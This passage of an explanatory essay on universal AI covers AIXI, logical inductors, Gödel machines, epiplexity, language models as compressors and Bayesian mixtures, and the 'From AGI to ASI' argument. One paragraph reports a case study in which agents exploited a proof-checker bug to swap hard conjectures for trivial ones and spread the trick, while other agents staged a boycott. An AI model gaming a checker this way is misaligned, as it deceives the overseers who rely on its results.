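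Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one large trader, in which those further down the list have less influence. On day $n$, it searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the total gain stays below \$1. If any single trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader could too. Its gain is limited, so no efficient trader can exploit them.

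Suitable prices exist only because each trader's orders must change continuously with the price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise, no price would balance the market. If their orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither. Continuity serves much the same purpose here as a reflective oracle's randomised answers.

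The criterion implies that if a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give each one a high probability by the day it appears, even if the proofs take much longer to find. If the digits of π are too hard to predict, the inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10 per cent to any distant digit being 7. It also learns to predict its own probabilities accurately. In the limit, its probabilities are logically consistent and dominate the universal semimeasure. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) summarises the dominance property as universal empirical induction, given enough time to think.

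However, no program can calculate in general how much time is enough. Suppose one could calculate, for any statement, a day after which its price must stay above 99 cents if the statement is provable, and could do the same for every other threshold below \$1. A second program could then search for a proof of the statement while also checking whether its price was below any of these thresholds after the corresponding day. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches \$1. The second program could therefore determine whether any given statement is provable, which is known to be impossible.

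Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm also has no way to focus on a particular question, such as whether a certain conjecture is true, whereas a person with only an hour would have to choose what to think about. Logical induction is therefore a convincing account of what reasonable mathematical beliefs look like in the long run, but it offers little guidance on how to use scarce time well. It is also only a method for forming beliefs, so an agent would still need a way to make decisions with them.

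### Machines that rewrite themselves by proof

AIXItl repeats the same enormous search at every step and never improves it. In 2003, Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which can replace any part of its own software. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment.

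A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that switching to the new software now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search. The proof therefore has to account for the possibility of finding a better rewrite later. A rewrite can also change the proof searcher, so the machine may get better at finding improvements. Unlike AIXItl, it can learn to allocate its computing time differently.

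A useful Gödel machine is hard to build for several reasons. The first proof search may take an impractically long time, and the machine can't speed it up until it has found a proof. The axioms must describe the environment well enough to prove something about future utility, which is hard outside simple artificial settings. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof from the axioms, so the machine may never adopt some good rewrites of its own code.

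New software that will itself act on proofs raises a further difficulty. To approve it in general, the machine would ideally prove that whatever the new software proves is true. But a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the machine can't prove this about software that uses the same axioms. Logical inductors avoid part of this problem because they learn to trust their own later probabilities without a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't turn that trust into a rule for rewriting software.

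The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement of proof. A language model proposes changes to the code of a programming agent, and the system tests the modified agent on programming tasks. The agent's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Testing a change takes much less computation than proving that it is an improvement, but a change that does well on a benchmark may not help elsewhere.

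### Whether an unlimited ideal is an ideal of intelligence

The computer scientist Pei Wang argues that intelligence should be defined as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition, an intelligent system has finite processing power, must handle tasks that can arrive at any moment, and must accept new information even if it conflicts with its existing beliefs. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, divides its time among competing tasks by priority and reports the best answer it has found so far.

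By this definition, AIXI isn't an extremely intelligent agent. Although it lacks knowledge of its environment, it has unlimited resources, so it never has to decide what to ignore. A human chess player's skill, for example, lies largely in knowing which few lines of play to check, and a machine that could check every line wouldn't need that skill.

Hutter's 2003 paper contains a general reply to Wang, though it doesn't address him directly. Hutter argues that a formal theory, even an incomputable one, is often a great step towards solving a problem, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. In this view, AIXI defines the problem, and practical systems come from restricting AIXI. Hutter's precedent is the *minimum description length* principle, a scaled-down form of universal induction. It is a practical method in statistics that prefers the model giving the shortest total description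 of itself and the data.

The work of Veness and colleagues supports Hutter up to a point. They used the theory to decide which two quantities to approximate, and the resulting program could learn many games. But context tree weighting came from data compression, and the sampled search extended a method already successful in programs for games such as Go. AIXI's definition did not specify how to make either fast. Hutter also accepts that a practical system should start with many special-purpose methods to reduce computation. In *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, Özkural (2018) likewise accepts Solomonoff's principle as a requirement for general AI but adds practical approximation, incremental learning and modularity to the requirements.

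Part of this disagreement is about what "intelligence" means, which no theorem can settle. The rest depends on whether the best agent with limited computation approximates the best agent with unlimited computation. If it does, studying the unlimited agent first is a good strategy, but if it has to learn different things, the unlimited agent may be a poor guide to what to build.

### What a limited observer can learn

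Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, provide evidence that limited observers do learn different things. They consider all programs that can model the data within a time limit $T$, and select the program $P$ with the smallest value of

$$\ell(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the expected number of bits needed to describe the data $X$ using it. For the selected program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

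Suppose a secure random-number generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computation can describe the output with little more than the seed and the generator's short program. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if secure generators exist, an observer limited to polynomial time finds almost as much randomness in such output as in real coin flips, and almost no structure. A simple deterministic calculation has therefore created information for the limited observer, though for the unlimited one it can't add more than the length of its program.

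Calculation can create structure as well as apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues studied *cellular automata*, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so eight bits specify any rule. They trained neural networks to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The networks quickly learned nearly everything under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly and extracted far more structure than under the other two. The three programs that generated the data are almost equally simple, so program length does not predict these differences.

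The order of the data can also matter to a limited observer, although an unlimited one gets the same total information whether it sees a chess game's moves before or after the final position. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on both orders. Networks that had to work out the moves from the final position had a harder task, but given enough computation they extracted more structure. After further training, they judged positions more accurately than the other networks but did no better at chess puzzles. This is modest evidence that the extra structure is useful elsewhere, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task. Their epiplexity figures are also estimates from training particular networks, since nobody can search through all programs.

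The experiment most relevant to the dispute between Wang and Hutter used rule 54 again. One kind of network predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct network did better, and it extracted more structure as it received more computation. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning to recognise moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and the estimated amount of structure dropped sharply, probably because that network had learned the simple rule and had enough computation to apply it repeatedly.

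In this example, the best model under limited computation was more complex than the rule that generated the data, and the extra content was knowledge that an unlimited predictor would never need. This supports Wang's view that limits change what an intelligent system has to learn. The ideal still correctly describes the result of learning when computation is plentiful. But Finzi and colleagues consider such a sudden switch to a simpler model uncommon. With natural data and realistic budgets, they expect more computation to reveal more structure, so a learner's model would grow more complex as its budget increased, even if the data had a very short explanation.

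## What trained sequence models show about the recipe

Large language models learn from natural data with limited computing resources, and they are the main practical test of how far prediction can go. Developers first train them to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, across a huge collection of text. They then train the models further by reinforcement learning on scored tasks, and give them software for searching, planning and using tools. The result looks like a rough copy of AIXI, with a trained network in place of the universal mixture. Whether it approximates AIXI depends first on what training for prediction produces.

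### Log loss as file size

Language models learn by minimising log loss, which is also the number of bits it takes to store the data. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) describes how *entropy coding* links the two by turning any probabilistic predictor into a lossless compressor. In one version, the encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to the predicted probabilities of the next symbol. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same way for the following symbol, and so on. The length of the final part equals the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence, and any number inside it identifies the sequence.

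Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 8/9 to the four bits that occur. The product of these probabilities is 1/4, so the log loss is two bits. An arithmetic code needs at most two bits more than the log loss, however long the file is, so halving the log loss roughly halves the compressed size of a long file. The decoder recovers the symbols by running the same predictor and dividing the interval in the same way.

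In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text, to compress images and audio. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, a standard audio format. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it must have adapted to the images and sounds as it read them.

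These figures leave out the size of the compressor. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and the decoder needs all of it. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) report in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* that large pretrained models compress worse than standard tools once the compressed size includes their parameters. The parameters should count if the model has to be sent along with the file. But to measure how well a trained model predicts new data, we can treat them as background information, like the oracle tape in Ebtekar and colleagues' theory.

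Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues also trained much smaller models on 165 gigabytes of raw text, images and audio. Even small models did well on several kinds of data they were trained on, but they generally transferred poorly to other kinds. Minimising log loss therefore does not automatically produce Chinchilla's success with sound, which needed scale, varied training data, or both.

### How training produces a mixture

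Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. Something picks a source $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, and then the source produces the sequence. The sequences as a whole then follow the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w_\nu \nu$, and the expected log loss of any predictor $\rho$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{\rho(x)}\right] = H(\xi) + D(\xi \,\|\, \rho).$$

The first term, the entropy of the data, is the same for every predictor. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if $\rho$ equals $\xi$. So the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian mixture, although nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

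For example, half the training sequences might come from a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and half from a coin that does so 10 per cent of the time. A perfectly trained network gives the first toss a 0.5 chance of heads, rising to 0.82 after one head and 0.89 after two. Its parameters don't change between tosses, but its internal state does, and that is enough for it to infer which coin produced the sequence. This ability to pick up a pattern from the input alone is called *in-context learning*. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models acquire it in the same way, by learning during training to do Bayesian inference about whatever task they are given.

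*Understanding is Compression* (2024) suggests that a fully trained large model makes it possible to bypass Solomonoff's incomputable prior. It does, but by learning a different mixture from Solomonoff's. A model trained on the web approaches the mixture of sources that produced the web, weighted by their frequency in the training data, whereas universal induction weights sources by program length.

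Real training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum, and Li and Teng's bounds show that the remaining error can be large in rare environments. Their proof uses the following construction. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a probability of $2^{-20}$ to some opening string of 20 bits. A flawed predictor could guess at random for the next million bits after that opening and add only about one bit to its average total loss, because that opening almost never occurs. In an environment that always begins with that string, the predictor would be useless for a million steps.

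Giving an important family of sources a larger share of the training mix tightens the bound on the model's extra error within that family. If one training sequence in a million comes from the family and the total excess loss is $\eta$ bits, the bound is of order $20 + 1{,}000{,}000\,\eta$. Raising the share to 1 per cent reduces this to about $7 + 100\,\eta$. Fine-tuning involves the same trade-off, since a model that gets 90 per cent of its later training from a new task has a strong guarantee on that task, but its bound on the original data weakens to about $3 + 10\,\eta$.

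### Networks trained on random programs

If the training frequencies determine the prior, one could choose them to imitate the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated data by running random programs of limited length and running time in a minimal programming language. Short programs came up more often, as the universal prior requires. The outputs typically used an alphabet of 128 symbols, and the group trained networks on them, in one case for 500,000 steps. The networks also predicted sequences from simpler sources, such as grammars and processes in which the next symbol depends on the last few.

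This is a computable imitation of universal induction, so it also depends on the choice of programming language, and the invariance theorem is less reassuring here. If the interpreter between two languages takes $c$ bits, Li and Teng's bound multiplies the training error by up to $4^c$, which is about a million for ten bits. This is only an upper bound.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use a second network to choose the programs. This network, the generator, writes programs in a language much like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used, and the first network, the learner, tries to predict the programs' output. Both networks start with random parameters, and the generator learns which programs to write through reinforcement learning.

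Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that is hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by inserting random bytes, from which the learner gains nothing. They settled on rewarding output that shifts the learner's parameters along the line of their recent movement. Output that the learner has already mastered hardly shifts them, and noise shifts them in unrelated directions.

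The learner never trained on natural data, though the group used its loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They tested it on text, images, speech, music and DNA. Its loss fell predictably as computation increased, at rates comparable to those of models trained directly on such data, except on DNA. For comparison, the group also used two other sources of artificial training data.

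| Training data | Text and code | Images, music and speech | Six in-context tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs from a fixed prior | Slow improvement | Slow improvement | Little sign of learning |
| Random grammars | Best of the three | Weaker than self-play | Strong on one task only |
| Programs chosen by self-play | Behind grammars | Best of the three | Improvement on all six |

The in-context tasks included reversing a string and looking up an item in a list, and the self-play model eventually did both almost perfectly. On addition, it first predicted common bytes, then copies of earlier bytes, and then assigned those copies less probability. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of the binary digits right, and by eight it was getting the upper half right too.

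The comparison with the fixed prior poses a problem for a simple version of the recipe. Both methods used the same language, in which every computable source has a program, but random sampling hardly ever produced anything worth learning. The only recognisable mathematical sequences produced by 164 million random programs were arithmetic ones. The generator found the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. An ideal universal predictor avoids this problem because it runs every program, but a network learns only from the samples it receives, so it also needs a way to find informative ones.

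Cowsik and colleagues divide what a model learns into universal structure, such as copying and recursion, and contingent information about a particular world. Self-play can supply only the universal structure. A model cannot learn which city is the capital of France from any number of program outputs. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the trend continues at the size of commercial models.

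### Testing a text model on program output

In the 2025 post *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, Wyeth ran the opposite experiment. If language models approximate universal induction, a model trained on text should be able to predict the output of random programs. Wyeth used Grau-Moya and colleagues' program generator to sample 10,000 binary sequences, then gave them as comma-separated bits to several sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For comparison, Wyeth ran the same test on a transformer trained specifically on such sequences and on context tree weighting models trained on 10,000 separate samples.

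The specialised transformer narrowly had the lowest total loss, and every version of GPT-2 easily beat the context tree models. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not consistently better than smaller ones. Wyeth suggests that the larger ones may take longer to recognise an unfamiliar kind of task, which would fit their slight advantage on long sequences. This was a one-week project, and the specialised transformer had only about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues gave theirs.

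Wyeth set out to refute the hypothesis, so GPT-2's success is some evidence for it, but it isn't clear what the success shows. A commenter on the post proposed that a model could search for patterns crudely, in an internal language expressive enough to describe most computations. Simple patterns would have exponentially more descriptions in such a language, so even random guessing would favour them. On this account, GPT-2 resembles universal induction because its internal language is expressive, whether or not it does anything like Bayesian averaging.

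In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the much stronger claim that next-token prediction approximates optimal inductive inference. They explain in-context learning by noting that the universal predictor converges to any computable source, so a suitable context can steer it toward that source. This is true of the universal predictor, but Li and Teng's construction shows that it need not hold for an approximation.

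### The argument of "From AGI to ASI"

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, present the most careful case that current methods could lead towards universal AI. The report came from Google DeepMind in June 2026, with a revision that autumn, and Hutter, Legg and Wyeth are among its authors. Its argument combines two results:

- Self-AIXI and AIQI show that, in principle, a predictor can do most of the work that AIXI does by searching.
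- Training on log loss can, in principle, produce a predictor that comes ever closer to universal induction as models and data grow.

Pretraining on broad enough data would then supply the predictor. The AIXI recipe adds explicit planning and decision-making, including search while the system is in use. Genewein and colleagues conclude that no known fundamental theoretical obstacle would stop this approach from reaching superintelligence, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also leave open how far planning software meets the ideal, and how far reinforcement learning teaches a model to make decisions without such software.

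A trained predictor should make planning faster. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) considers a system that searches for a solution by trying candidates in order of their probability. If the solution takes $T$ seconds to run and $\ell$ bits to describe under the system's predictor, the search takes about $2^\ell\, T$ seconds. For a solution with a 40-bit description and a run time of a millisecond, the search takes about 35 years. If earlier experience has shortened the description to 20 bits, for instance because the system has learned short names for useful pieces of code, the search takes about 17 minutes. Such shortcuts don't help AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but a real agent may depend on them completely.

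The connection between the two results is weaker. Self-AIXI and AIQI learn from the consequences of their own actions, whereas pretraining uses records of what people did. A model trained only on such records can develop the self-delusion seen in the prize-or-frog game, which Genewein and colleagues list among the problems that might require major changes to current methods. Reinforcement learning should help, because the model then learns from the consequences of its own choices. But this happens only in environments that developers build, so the correction may not carry over to situations that look more like the original records.

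Reinforcement learning also needs a score, and a capable agent may find unintended ways to raise it. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. The agents that cheated acted much as AIXI would, since AIXI chooses whatever actions it expects to maximise its reward. Several other agents tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

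### Continual learning, long contexts and planning

Genewein and colleagues name three practical weaknesses of current models, and the autumn revision still lists all three. Each weakness concerns something that AIXI has by definition.

AIXI updates its beliefs after every percept. A deployed language model usually has frozen parameters, so anything it learns later has to fit into its context or into notes it can look up. Such notes let a system build on its earlier work, and some people count them as continual learning in a broad sense, but they don't improve the network itself. Training the network further risks weakening what it learned before, as the fine-tuning bound suggests. Of the three weaknesses, this one seems to have changed least by late 2026.

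AIXI also remembers its whole history, whereas very long inputs still cause trouble for language models. Li and Teng's guarantees cover only sequences as long as those in training, and they list longer ones as an open problem. But recent systems can finish jobs that seem to require a very long memory. In 2026, AI ported Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A limited context is less of an obstacle, at least in work of this kind, because a system can divide the job into pieces and look up the parts it needs, and a compiler or test will catch many of its mistakes.

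The claim about planning needs the most qualification. To support it, Genewein and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models struggled to make decisions in interactive environments. Since then, OpenAI's system has proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and another OpenAI system has found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Such systems seem able to pursue a long plan. But in both cases a failed attempt wasted only computation, and the system could check its results before relying on them. These successes are much weaker evidence about planning where there is only one chance, as with the one-way door.

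### Universal bias or human data

If the recipe keeps working, one explanation is that trained networks share universal induction's preference for short programs. Some theory supports this. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that a wide network with randomly chosen parameters is disproportionately likely to compute something a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks can encode small circuits directly, so this resembles a bias towards short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, in the limit of very complex tasks, minimising log loss plus a suitable penalty on weight size compresses as well as the best short program. That result assumes that training finds the best possible weights, which practical methods don't guarantee. *In-Context Learning and Occam’s Razor* connects in-context learning with a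 preference for simple models.

Another explanation is that the models owe their abilities mainly to people. Human text contains the results of centuries of observation, already sorted into useful concepts. Alexander Lerchner proposes an "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. *From AGI to ASI*, which Lerchner co-wrote, asks what a modern model would achieve if all its training text dated from before Newton, and considers it highly improbable that the model would arrive at general relativity. But this would reveal a weakness in the model only if an ideal predictor would do better with the same text, and text that old may not contain the necessary measurements. The new proofs of 2026 show that AI can go beyond what people have already worked out, but they don't refute Lerchner, because a new proof may need only existing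 concepts.

The evidence from artificial data supports part of each explanation. Cowsik and colleagues' learner improved on photographs and speech without training on any human data, so some of what models learn is general. Yet random grammars, which people designed with language in mind, worked better for text and code. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, by the No Free Lunch argument, training data alone cannot determine how a network behaves on unseen inputs. Some of the generalisation in these experiments must therefore come from the network's architecture and training method.

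Wyeth's test didn't separate the effect of a universal bias from that of human data, because it didn't control for how familiar the patterns were. A more decisive test could compare two sets of sequences, one with short, fast programs but patterns that rarely appear in human text, and one with longer programs but patterns that are common there. A language model should need fewer examples to learn the first set if its ability comes mostly from a universal bias, and fewer to learn the second if it comes mostly from human data. Researchers would have to choose the reference machine before seeing any results, to avoid Sterkenburg's objection that every computable learner approximates universal induction on some machine.

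Repeating the self-play experiment with models a thousand times larger would also help. If their loss on natural data kept falling at the same rate, contingent information would matter less than most people assume. An early plateau would suggest that human data supplies most of what larger models add. Another experiment would be to train very different architectures on identical data. If they all generalised in the same way, architecture could hardly explain how they generalise.

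These tests all concern the predictor. To test whether reinforcement learning supplies the decision-making, one could give a pretrained model unfamiliar games with the structure of the prize-or-frog example before and after that stage. A model that has learned to act should no longer treat its own choices as evidence about the hidden facts.
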